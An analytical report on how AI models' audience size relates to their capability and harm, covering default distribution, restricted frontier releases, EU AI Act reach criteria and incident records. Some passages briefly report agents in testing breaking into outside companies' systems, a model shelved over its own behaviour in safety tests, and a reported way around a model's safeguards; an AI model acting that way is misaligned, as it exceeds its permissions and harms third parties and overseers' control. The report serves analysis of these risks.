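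Copilot ran mainly on OpenAI's models, which also powered ChatGPT while it was gaining hundreds of millions of users, so a weak model can't explain Copilot's low adoption. In the adoption model described earlier, a worker compares a new tool with the best alternative, and for many workers that was ChatGPT in another browser tab. Copilot could read company files, which ChatGPT often could not, but this evidently didn't persuade most people to use it.

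Copilot supports the view that people adopt what is useful, since Microsoft could add the button to their computers but couldn't make them press it. It also shows that a capable model isn't enough to make a product useful. Predictions of Copilot's reach based on either benchmark scores or the number of computers with the button would have been far off.

Microsoft has since changed both the product and its distribution. In September 2026, it began replacing its separate versions of Copilot with a simpler, unified assistant, a change that Rubino (2026) calls a strategic reset in *The AI built for work*. In October, it extended AI features to every member of its Microsoft 365 Family and Premium plans (Giret, 2026, *Microsoft 365 Consumer Subscriptions Are Transitioning to Shared AI Benefits*). This will expose more people to the features, but how much they rely on them will probably depend more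 on whether the new assistant is better.

### Meta AI and Grok

Outside search, Meta AI is the strongest example of a mediocre model with a huge audience. Meta put the assistant in WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and Messenger, including their search bars. In May 2025, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told shareholders that it had a billion monthly users across these apps.

Meta AI then ran on Llama, Meta's own family of models. Developers on OpenRouter, who compared Llama with alternatives, were abandoning it that year, but it still reached a billion people through apps they already had.

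The figure of a billion monthly users is weak evidence of how much people relied on Meta AI. Some may have asked a single question, and others might have started a conversation by accident while looking for a contact in the search bar. WhatsApp alone had more than 3 billion monthly users, so at most a third of them used Meta AI in a given month. A third is still a far larger share than Copilot had among office workers. Meta AI was free, and people could try it without asking an employer.

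Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions publicly on the social network X. When a user mentions Grok in a reply to a post, its answer appears below, where thousands of people may read it. Counts of Grok's users therefore leave out most of the people it can affect.

On July 8, 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler, and xAI deleted the posts. A day later, the company released Grok 4, which was among the best models on several benchmarks. On July 12, xAI apologized for the posts and blamed a change in the code that controlled how Grok replied on X, not the underlying model. Building a model into a popular app can therefore expose many people to the failures of strong models as well as weak ones.

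### Whether better models will close the gap

The gap between reach and capability might be temporary. Companies rushed early models into popular products and have since replaced them with better ones, so default features may eventually run on models close to the frontier.

A new capability probably caused much of the Gemini app's growth between July and October 2025, when Google reported a rise from 450 million to 650 million monthly users. In August, Google released a popular image editor, nicknamed Nano Banana, while Gemini's place on Android phones changed more gradually. This timing is only partial evidence, and market shares can't separate the effect of Gemini's better models from that of its wider distribution. To measure each effect, researchers would have to install the app by default for a random group of people, much as Allcott and colleagues did with Bing.

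Siri, Apple's voice assistant, is a clearer case, because Apple's distribution channel kept growing while its AI lagged behind. Apple promised a much better Siri in 2024 and failed to deliver it for two years. Meanwhile, the iPhone 17 outsold its predecessor, and Counterpoint Research concluded that AI was not a main reason people bought iPhones. It also noted that any AI feature Apple launched would reach many customers at once.

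Apple describes the third generation of its models as custom-built "in collaboration with Google". It released its new assistant, Siri AI, to the public on September 14, 2026, according to Miller (2026), *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data*. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* still calls the assistant a beta. It works only on the iPhone 15 Pro and newer models, launched in English, and was not initially available on iPhones in the European Union.

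In this case, reach came before capability. A company with hundreds of millions of customers has a strong reason to get a better model, and a developer such as Google has a strong reason to supply one. If this happens often, reach and capability will rise together even when people don't choose a product for its AI. That would support weak recoupling, but for a different reason than the original reply gave.

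The new models don't close the gap for every feature. Apple's most capable one runs on servers and handles complex reasoning and tasks that need other tools. The phone still runs a model with 3 billion parameters, the same size as in 2024. Apple also developed an on-device model with 20 billion parameters, only 1 to 4 billion of which are active at a time. Some devices with Apple Intelligence can't run it, according to MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple’s Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced*. Notification summaries still run on the phone, according to Courier, which sells notification software.

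The small model has improved, though apparently by less than the standard server model. In Apple's tests, human graders preferred the new 3-billion-parameter model to its 2025 predecessor on 45.6% of prompts and preferred the predecessor on 23.3%. For the server model, the figures were 64.7% and 8.7%. The gap between the small model and the server model has probably widened, although the tests did not measure it because graders compared each model only with its predecessor.

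A single iPhone can therefore use a strong model when its owner asks Siri a hard question and a weak one when it condenses dozens of notifications. Automatic features run so often that they have to be fast, cheap to run and sometimes private. Better models may largely close the gap for assistants that people consult deliberately. The gap will probably last for automatic features, although each generation of small models should make fewer mistakes than the one before.

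### What competition authorities have done

Courts and regulators can also change defaults. In 2024, a federal court in Washington found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Google spent $26 billion a year to be the default search engine in browsers and on Android devices, according to court records cited by Allcott and colleagues.

In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta barred Google from signing exclusive contracts to distribute Search, its Chrome browser, Google Assistant or the Gemini app. He included Gemini to try to keep Google from using the same kind of exclusive deal to give its chatbot an advantage. Google could keep Chrome and continue to pay for default placement, but had to share some search data with competitors. In December, the judge limited default-placement contracts to one year.

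The experiment with Bing suggests that data sharing will change little. Allcott and colleagues estimate that the share of Bing searches that lead to a click would rise from 23.5% to 24.8% if Bing had all of Google's data on searches and clicks. The limit on contracts could matter more, because it gives competitors a yearly chance to become the default.

Italy's competition authority opened an investigation in July 2025 into whether Meta had abused its position by building its AI assistant, Meta AI, into WhatsApp. In December, it ordered Meta to suspend new terms that would have kept rival chatbots off the app. In Australia, Microsoft added its AI assistant, Copilot, to household Microsoft 365 plans and raised their prices. The country's consumer regulator sued in October 2025, alleging that Microsoft had misled about 2.7 million customers by not clearly telling them they could keep a cheaper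 plan without Copilot. Microsoft apologized and offered refunds.

A common alternative to a preset default is the choice screen, which asks people to pick a product when they set up a device or browser. Kandula (2026) notes in *Competition by Design* that regulators rely on these screens with little evidence that they change markets. Allcott and colleagues estimate that a choice screen in Chrome would raise Bing's share by only 1.3 percentage points, because most people would choose the search engine they know. Making Bing the default in every browser would raise its share by 39 points, but many people would end up with a search engine they like less, a loss the researchers estimate at $73 per person per year.

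A compromise would be to make Bing the default at first and show the choice screen after people had tried Bing. They estimate that this would reduce Google's share by 15 points and leave consumers about as well off as before. The same approach for AI assistants would give lesser-known products a large audience before anyone had chosen them. Some of those products would be less reliable than the ones they replaced, so a remedy that helps competition could also widen the gap between reach and capability, at least until the choice screen appeared.

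## Restricted models and harms that need few users

Search engines and phones give modest AI models enormous audiences. The most capable models often have fewer users than weaker ones from the same company. One reason is that companies reserve the models that are most expensive to run for paying users. Since April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have also restricted or delayed several models because they judged them too dangerous to release freely.

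### What free users get

Before August 2025, ChatGPT users could choose a model from a menu that included slower reasoning models, but most stayed with GPT-4o. On a given day, 7% of Plus subscribers and fewer than 1% of free users used a reasoning model, according to figures from Sam Altman quoted in Willison (2025). Plus subscribers had already paid for these models, so price can't explain why 93% of them didn't use one. Many probably didn't know what the menu entries meant, or had questions that GPT-4o answered well enough.

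When OpenAI released GPT-5 that month, it added a router, a program that classified each question and sent some to a reasoning model. Daily use of reasoning models soon rose to 7% of free users and 24% of Plus subscribers. Most of these people got a stronger model because OpenAI changed the default, not because they had looked for one.

Most users had the router for four months. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that OpenAI removed it in December 2025 for free users and for subscribers to Go, a cheap plan. These users then got GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in its series, unless they manually selected a reasoning model.

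Reasoning models cost more to run, which probably influenced OpenAI's decision to roll back the router. They can also take minutes to answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, an unnamed source said the router had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users. OpenAI said only that free and Go users preferred the ordinary chat. If the source is right, better answers made the product less popular because people had to wait for them. The router had also sent messages showing signs of distress to models designed to handle them. OpenAI justified dropping this feature by pointing to GPT-5.2 Instant's better scores on safety tests.

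The gap between free and paid models has since narrowed and widened again. In May 2026, OpenAI began giving GPT-5.5 Instant to all ChatGPT users, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). In August, it gave Plus and Pro subscribers GPT-5.6 Sol and everyone on the free and Go plans GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model of that family. Other customers then moved to GPT-6, while free and Go users stayed with Luna, even when they pressed the "Think" button for harder questions, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. About nine in ten users don't pay, so they can't use ChatGPT's best models.

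For everyday questions, the difference may be small. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that, in an internal test on financial, medical and legal questions, answers with at least one factual error were about 62% less common with Luna and 68% less common with Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant. For every 100 faulty answers from the old model, Luna would give 38 and Sol 32. Free users, who get Luna, would therefore get about a fifth more faulty answers than subscribers using Sol, but far fewer than they got in the spring. OpenAI also gave free users unlimited text chats, but they would have to ask about 2.6 times as many questions as before to get as many faulty answers.

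The gap probably matters more for long tasks. In its launch post for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reports that the model's lead over its other models grows with task length and complexity. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models, and Anthropic planned to include it in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks, until June 22, 2026. After that, subscribers would have to buy extra credits to use it until the company had enough computing capacity. Even customers willing to pay can therefore lose access to a model when the developer runs short of chips.

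### Models held back for safety

Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a company limiting a model's reach because of its capability. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote in the model's system card, which describes its tests, that it was not making the model generally available because of a large increase in capabilities. Anthropic was mainly worried about the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws.

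Instead, Anthropic gave the model to organizations that could use it to find and repair such flaws. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 others. In June, the company invited about 150 more. That is very few customers for a leading model, but its reach extended beyond them because the partners maintain software that billions of people depend on. A faulty repair could affect people who had never heard of the model.

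On June 9, about two months after the restricted release, Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the public. Fable 5 and the new restricted version, Mythos 5, are the same underlying model. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. The weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers these requests instead. ChatGPT's router, by contrast, had sent some questions to a stronger model.

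Anthropic says this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. But the share depends heavily on a person's work, because Opus 4.8, the older model, handles most requests about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones. A biologist paying for Fable 5 might get most answers from Opus 4.8, while a novelist would hardly ever notice the classifiers.

In Anthropic's tests of the safeguards, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards on any request, and found none. The UK AI Security Institute made some progress toward one in a short test. Anthropic does not expect to prevent such methods completely, but hopes to make them slow and difficult enough that it can catch people before they use them widely.

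Three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone, which cut their reach to zero, while Opus 4.8 and its other weaker models stayed available (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

According to Anthropic, officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company replied that the method was narrow and could draw similar abilities out of public models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which faced no such controls. It also objected to the recall of a model it had deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". The model was only three days old, so that figure presumably counts everyone who could use it. The department lifted the controls on June 30. In a notice quoted by Willison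 (2026), Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day.

OpenAI went through a similar process with GPT-6 Astra. In early August, it slowed the release because it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A model with "critical" abilities might find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI later decided that Astra met this definition and released it anyway. On September 3, it announced that selected organizations would get the model first, and paying customers and developers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI limited the model's strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

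OpenAI had planned to put the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in ChatGPT and Codex, its programming agent, in October. It was meant to carry out more complex tasks with less help, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). The trouble was the model's own behavior in tests, whereas Anthropic had worried mostly about what people might do with Mythos Preview. Classifiers that block dangerous requests from users do little about a model's own behavior.

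### A delay of months or a lasting gap

For paying customers, most of these restrictions have been short.

| Model | Restriction | Wider access | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Selected organizations only, from early April | Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards, on June 9 | About two months |
| Claude Fable 5 | Off for everyone from June 12 | Restored from July 1 | Almost three weeks |
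| GPT-6 Astra | Release slowed in early August | Paying customers in September | About a month |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved on September 28 | None, but OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November | About a month behind the original plan |

Prices have also fallen. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens for Mythos Preview in April and $10 for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. By November, Mythos 5.2 started at $8, about a third of the April price.

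The restrictions on hacking and biology have lasted longer. Anthropic has offered every Mythos model only to vetted organizations, and *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the same arrangement in November, with a public version (Fable 5.2) and a restricted version (Mythos 5.2) of one underlying model. The two hardly differ outside the sensitive subjects. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The lasting gap is therefore in a few dangerous skills, and the public gets the rest of the model's capability at the same time as the vetted organizations or soon after.

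Models that companies use only internally are harder to judge. In August, Anthropic disclosed a "Model 2" that it used heavily for programming, agent work and generating data but did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The decision not to release it may have little to do with danger. Anthropic called the model one of many exploratory versions that it never intended to sell, and the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos.

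In November, however, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. If the companies did, the most capable systems might have only a few thousand users for years. Judging by 2026, the delays may be shorter, but that year's examples are models for which the companies found safeguards they considered good enough.

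An internal model can still affect the public. If it writes code for a company's products or text used to train later models, its mistakes may reach people who never use the model.

### Why some harms need few users

In the harm formula, a failure that costs one person $1 million counts the same as a million failures that cost $1 each, so very severe failures can cause large total harm even with few users. With a disaster, such as an attack that shuts down a power grid, people also care how likely it is to happen at all, which average harm doesn't show.

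Suppose each user of a model has a small chance, p, of causing a disaster in a given year, whether by accident or on purpose. The chance that one particular user doesn't cause one is 1 − p. If users are independent, the chance that none of N users does is that number multiplied by itself N times. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^N$$

The table shows the results when p is one in ten million.

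| Users | Chance of at least one disaster | Expected number of disasters |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 1 million | 10% | 0.1 |
| 10 million | 63% | 1 |
| 100 million | Nearly 100% | 10 |
| 1 billion | Nearly 100% | 100 |

When an AI system has few users, the chance of at least one disaster grows almost in proportion to their number. Beyond about ten million users, that chance levels off as it nears 100%, but the expected number of disasters keeps growing. If society can recover from each disaster, cutting users from a billion to a hundred million prevents 90 of 100 expected disasters. The same cut achieves almost nothing if society can't recover from even one, because at least one remains almost certain.

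A more capable model may raise p, the chance of harm per user, by giving a malicious user a better chance of success or by doing more damage when it makes a mistake by itself. If p rose from one in ten million to one in 100,000, only 10,000 users would produce the 10% chance of harm that previously took a million. A restricted model with few users could then be as dangerous as a weaker model with many.

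A developer can reduce either the number of users or p, the chance of a disaster per user. If p is one in ten million, the developer could keep the total chance of a disaster at 1% by limiting the model to about 100,000 users. With a hundred million users, it would need safeguards that make p a thousand times smaller. Anthropic relied on limiting users for Mythos Preview and on safeguards for Fable 5.

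Real users don't all pose the same risk. Among a hundred million people, there might be 1,000 who would try to cause a disaster, each with a 1% chance of succeeding, while everyone else poses no risk. The expected number of disasters is again ten. Excluding those 1,000 people would eliminate the risk while keeping almost all of the users, but a company can't easily identify them in advance. A company can vet a few hundred organizations, but for a mass audience it is easier to screen requests, as Fable 5's classifiers do.

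Independence is also doubtful, because users share the same model and safeguards. For example, there might be a 50% chance that the safeguards contain a serious hole, with p equal to one in five million if they do and zero if they don't. The average p is still one in ten million, so the expected number of disasters among a hundred million users is still ten. But the chance of at least one disaster is only about 50%, because there is a 50% chance that no hole exists. If one does exist, about 20 disasters would be expected.

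Nobody knows the value of p for any model, so these figures show only how risk relates to the number of users. Some harms don't require public users. Agents in testing have broken into outside companies' systems, and OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after one such incident, according to Fortune (2026). Restricting a model's customers does nothing to prevent this kind of failure, which depends on how well the developer isolates and monitors its own systems.

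### Risks from reach and risks from capability

The European Union's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose AI models that pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk to society. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), an outside study published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, examines how regulators could take the number of users into account. It distinguishes between risks that come from reach and risks that come from frontier capability.

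A model that isn't especially capable can still pose a risk if many people use it. Röttger and colleagues are mainly concerned with bias in how a chatbot selects and frames information. For example, a model that tends to argue against regulating AI could shift public opinion over millions of conversations. They give similar examples involving gender stereotypes, American cultural norms and misleading answers about climate change.

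Risks from capability, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, could be catastrophic, but experts disagree about how likely they are. Röttger and colleagues think reach alone can't plausibly cause a catastrophe, but they conclude that the risks from reach are "almost certainly materialising right now" because so many people already use these models. They don't measure the damage but infer it from heavy use and known biases. That inference seems safe if the claim is only that some harm is occurring, but it is little help in estimating how much.

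They also associate risks from reach with ordinary use, and risks from capability more with deliberate misuse. The second association has weakened since 2025. GPT-6.1 Astra failed its tests because of how it behaved, and no malicious user directed the agents that broke into other companies' systems. Some models also combine both kinds of risk. Fable 5 was Anthropic's most capable public model at its launch, and the company says it was available to hundreds of millions of people within days.

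Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model by giving it an input that it responds to. They leave out people who only see its output or are subject to its decisions, because otherwise almost every internet user would count. This definition makes reach measurable, but it excludes a tenant rejected by a landlord's screening model. It probably also excludes people who receive Apple's notification summaries, since they never ask the model for anything. Search overviews are a borderline case, because people type a question but may not know that a language model will answer it. Counting only direct use could therefore miss some of the default features that give weak models their largest audiences.

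### How the AI Act counts reach

Recital 110 of the Act, part of the explanatory text that precedes its articles, states that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and with its reach. Under Recital 111, a model poses systemic risk if it has either high-impact capabilities or a significant effect on the EU market because of its reach.

In practice, capability comes first. A model falls under the extra rules if it has high-impact capabilities, and the law presumes that it does when its training used more than a set amount of computation. The Commission can also classify a model that has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists seven criteria for that decision. Five concern the model itself:

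- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the computation used in training
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
- results on benchmarks and other tests of capability

The other two concern reach. The Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. It must also consider the number of registered end-users, for which the annex sets no threshold.

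It is less clear whether the Commission could classify a model on reach alone. The wording of Recital 111 suggests that it could. But Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and that definition is hard to apply to a mediocre chatbot with a huge audience. Articles carry more legal weight than recitals, so a company would have an argument against such a classification.

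Röttger and colleagues propose a way to count the users. Every month, each company that offers a model would report how many people had sent it more than a minimum number of requests through an app or an API. The minimum should be above one, so that a single question doesn't count as use. Regulators would then add up the figures for each model across all the companies that offer it.

They suggest two thresholds. A company would have to report once it had thousands of users, which they expect would cover hundreds of companies. Reach would count toward systemic risk only when a model had millions of users. Nobody had the data to set exact figures, so they recommend collecting reports for several months first.

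They reject surveys because people rarely know which model they are using, an objection that ChatGPT's routing supports. They also reject public figures such as download counts. Companies' own records are more precise but still contain some double counting, and regulators would have to trust the companies to report honestly.

If regulators waited for several monthly reports before applying the extra rules, they could also act too late, because most users might already have moved to the next model. Each of ChatGPT's free models would have passed a threshold of a few million users almost at once, and OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant after three months. For a product as large as ChatGPT, the company could predict the number of users and assess the model before launch.

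Even with good counts, the extra rules may not suit risks from reach. Röttger and colleagues examined the third draft of the code of practice that explains how companies can comply with the rules. All four risks given special attention in the draft came from frontier capabilities, while discrimination and harm to democracy appeared only on a secondary list. Some duties, such as protecting a model's parameters from theft, would not make a chatbot less biased. Others would be more useful, since companies could include tests for bias in the risk reports they must write.

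Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that a broader criterion has drawbacks. It would place duties on more companies and require regulators to assess social effects as well as technical hazards, and it might distract them from the most dangerous models. Judgments about political bias would also be more contentious than judgments about hacking.

As of late 2026, the Commission does not appear to have publicly classified any model because of its reach. It may have had little need to, because the companies with the largest audiences also train some of the largest models, and those probably qualify through their training computation. Reach would matter most for small, cheap models in popular products, which may fall below the computation threshold even when they have hundreds of millions of users.

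## Whether total harm rises with capability

The EU's AI Act uses capability as its main guide to harm. Records of past incidents are a partial test of that idea. They include a great deal of harm from systems with little capability, often used by institutions that gave the people affected no choice. But they can't show whether total harm grows from one generation of AI to the next, which depends largely on whether failure rates fall as fast as audiences grow.

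### What the incident records contain

The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project launched in November 2020, collects reports of harm and near misses involving AI. By October 2025 it held more than 1,200 incidents. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used the database to examine how AI systems come to do harm.

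CSET had already reviewed more than 200 incidents in detail. Hoffmann looked for recurring patterns in the events that led from the use of a system to the harm, and found six "mechanisms":

- harm by design, when someone builds a system to do harm, such as an app that makes fake nude images
- misuse of a system that its developer did not intend for harm
- attacks on AI systems
- AI failures, which include errors, malfunctions and bias
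- failures of human oversight, when the people who should catch an error don't
- integration harm, when a system works as intended but does damage in the setting where someone has put it

The reviewed incidents were not a random sample, so Hoffmann tested the six categories on 200 randomly selected incidents. AI failures contributed to 89 of them, far more than any other mechanism. In 48 cases, there was too little information about the system to distinguish misuse from harm by design.

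Hoffmann concludes that the risk of harm so far "correlates only weakly with model capabilities". Many of the incidents involve systems that do a single job and would score close to zero on a general benchmark. Hoffmann thinks how people design, test and use a system matters more than how capable it is.

### Systems that people did not choose

One of the worst cases comes from the UK, where immigrants had to pass an English test run by the testing organization ETS. To catch people who had sent someone else to take the test, ETS used voice-recognition software that looked for the same voice on several recordings. Over three years, the software flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious. ETS declared a result invalid only if two employees agreed, which they did for more than half of the flagged tests. The rest were classified as questionable. The British government then canceled thousands of visas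 and began deportations.

Software that flags nearly everyone gives a reviewer almost no information. Suppose a fifth of the test takers had cheated and the software caught them all. For every 100 test takers, it would also have flagged 77 honest people. Since reviewers rejected more than half of the flagged tests, at least 28 of those 77 would have lost a valid result.

In Arkansas, an algorithm decided how many hours of home care people with disabilities would get under Medicaid, the public health insurance program. It mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and produced wrong results for more than 19% of the people in the program. Many lost hours of care although their health had not changed. They complained, but neither the state agency nor the software company found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the algorithm.

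The sepsis tool that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, which missed two thirds of cases, reached patients through software their hospitals already used. Many American hospitals keep patient records in software from Epic, the tool's maker, and could switch the tool on inside it. Epic's software distributed the tool much as Google Search distributes AI Overviews, although patients could not skip the tool's result as search users can skip an overview.

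The claim that people adopt what is useful assumes that the person who chooses a system also suffers from its mistakes. In these cases an agency, a testing company or a hospital chose the system, and someone else bore most of the harm. An agency may find an inaccurate system useful because it is cheap or makes decisions look objective. Sometimes the law requires people to use a system. Hoffmann describes NarxCare, a tool that scores patients' risk of opioid misuse. Many American states require doctors to consult it before prescribing certain drugs, and in some states police can see the data without a warrant. Doctors who fear for their licenses follow the scores, and some patients in severe pain have trouble getting medication.

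These systems reach thousands or millions of people rather than billions. They do so much harm because their errors are severe and few get caught, even when the law or a company's rules require a person to review the result. A more accurate system would probably have harmed fewer people in all these cases. But nothing in the way institutions chose these systems ensured that a weak one would reach only a few people.

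### What an incident count leaves out

The examples show that weak systems can do serious harm. But Hoffmann did not score the systems for capability or calculate a correlation, so the examples don't show that capability and harm are only weakly correlated. Elsewhere, Hoffmann makes the more modest claim that a system's tendency to do harm is "not always tied to its capabilities", and the evidence supports that well.

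To calculate a correlation, researchers would need to know which model was involved in each incident, which outsiders often can't find out, and how often people used each system. Suppose a database held 50 incidents from an old screening tool that had made a million decisions, and 500 from a chatbot that had answered a trillion questions. The chatbot would account for ten times as many incidents, but the screening tool would have caused one per 20,000 decisions and the chatbot one per two billion answers.

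Usage figures would let researchers separate harm per use from reach. Total harm also depends on the size of each incident, and one entry in the database can represent harm to one person or to thousands. COMPAS, an algorithm that predicts whether defendants will commit another crime, wrongly labeled Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The journalists who discovered this examined scores for more than 18,000 people.

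The database also relies on press coverage, which distorts the record. Hoffmann expects it to contain too many striking cases and too few mundane ones, such as a scheduling program that gives Starbucks workers unpredictable hours. This could inflate the share of incidents from new generative models, which journalists follow closely. But if the errors of more capable systems are harder to notice, journalists will miss more of them, and those systems will look safer than they are.

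The growth of the database doesn't show that harm is growing either. Its editors added 279 incidents, nearly a quarter of the total, in 2025 before Hoffmann's study appeared. Some of these incidents probably happened years earlier. Entry 1,057, for example, concerns antisemitic results in Google's image search in August 2017. To compare old systems with new ones, researchers would have to sort incidents by the date of the harm and the age of the system, not by the date of the entry.

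### Models that know more and guess more

Better models should give fewer wrong answers, and over several generations they have. But among models on sale at the same time, those that answer the most questions correctly can also give the most wrong answers, because models differ in how often they guess when they lack the answer.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 6,000 expert-level questions in business, law, health, the humanities, science and software engineering, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*. The firm divides the number of wrong answers by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. It calls the result the hallucination rate, but "guessing rate" is a better description. A model with a rate of 59% gives a wrong answer to 59 of every 100 questions it doesn't answer correctly.

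That is the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Astra then ranked second both in Artificial Analysis' general index and in the share of AA-Omniscience questions answered correctly. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest guessing rate on the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%.

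The share of all questions that a model gets wrong depends on both its knowledge and its guessing:

$$w = (1 - a)\,g$$

Here a is the share of questions the model answers correctly and g is its guessing rate. Carbon's published scores imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and between 4% and 5% incorrectly. If Astra answered two thirds correctly, which is close to the best scores a month earlier, it answered about 20% incorrectly. Astra would then give more correct answers than Carbon but also more than four times as many wrong ones. At its own guessing rate, Astra would have to answer 92% of the questions correctly to give as few wrong answers as Carbon.

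A low guessing rate doesn't always mean a model is good. On an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model that declined every question would score 0% and be useless. The benchmark tests what models remember, whereas a chatbot that can search the web has less need to guess.

Still, reliability has improved quickly. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, even the best models gave only slightly more right answers than wrong ones, as Artificial Analysis (2025) reported. Less than a year later, the leading model's right answers exceeded its wrong ones by 44 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a guessing rate of 92%, and its successor GPT-6 Astra had one of 51%, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). (The 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from a revised set of questions that leaves out the easiest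 ones, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's models have become worse.)

An upgrade can make some kinds of error more common. GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than its predecessor on the general index but 14 points lower on one of the firm's coding tests, because it was more likely to leave out key facts. A company that relied on the general score could have switched to the new model and got worse answers to the questions it cared about.

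### Whether failure rates fall as fast as audiences grow

ChatGPT's weekly users grew by half, from about 800 million in late 2025 to 1.2 billion by the end of September 2026. If people kept using it as often as before, the failure rate had to fall by a third to keep the number of failures constant.

OpenAI's own tests suggest a much larger fall, with free users' switch to GPT-5.6 Luna in August cutting the rate of faulty answers by 62%. If each person asked as many questions as before, the number of faulty answers would have dropped by 43%, even counting all the growth in users since late 2025 (1.5 × 0.38 = 0.57).

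There is some reason to doubt the exact figures. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its announcement first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2%, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Hours later the figures were 2% and 9.4%, and OpenAI kept changing them, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). The company said it had made fixes so that the numbers would represent its best estimate for the model people could use. Both versions show a large improvement, 66% in the first and 79% in the second, but Astra's own reported rate fell by about half within hours. OpenAI also released Astra only to paying customers, so most ChatGPT users did not benefit.

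For ordinary factual questions, the evidence suggests that the failure rate fell faster than the audience grew, at least in 2026. This evidence comes mostly from companies' tests on selected questions. The pattern may not hold for earlier periods, when audiences grew faster, or for products whose makers use the cheapest model they can.

### People in distress and the replies they get

In conversations about suicide, a single bad reply can do serious harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The table shows how many users these rates would represent if they stayed the same as the audience grew.

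| Weekly users | Signs of suicidal planning or intent (0.15%) | Signs of psychosis or mania (0.07%) |
|---|---|---|
| 800 million (late 2025) | 1.2 million | 560,000 |
| 900 million (February 2026) | 1.35 million | 630,000 |
| 1.2 billion (September 2026) | 1.8 million | 840,000 |

The two groups overlap, so adding the columns would count some people twice. Multiplying the weekly numbers by 52 would also overcount, because some of the same people return each week. The rates may also have changed since October 2025, as ChatGPT has gained hundreds of millions of users who may differ from earlier users in age, country and how they use it.

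The estimates are also uncertain because such conversations are rare. Suppose 0.1% of users are at risk, and a detector finds 80% of them but also wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else. It will flag 0.15% of users, and nearly half of those flagged will not be at risk. If the detector wrongly flags 0.14% instead, the estimate rises by almost half even though nobody's behavior has changed. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its numbers significantly.

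These are counts of people in distress, not people ChatGPT has harmed. Any product with a billion users will have many who are thinking about suicide, and most of them would be in distress even if they didn't use it. In the harm formula, their conversations count as uses, and a failure is a bad reply, such as one that encourages suicide or ignores a clear sign of danger.

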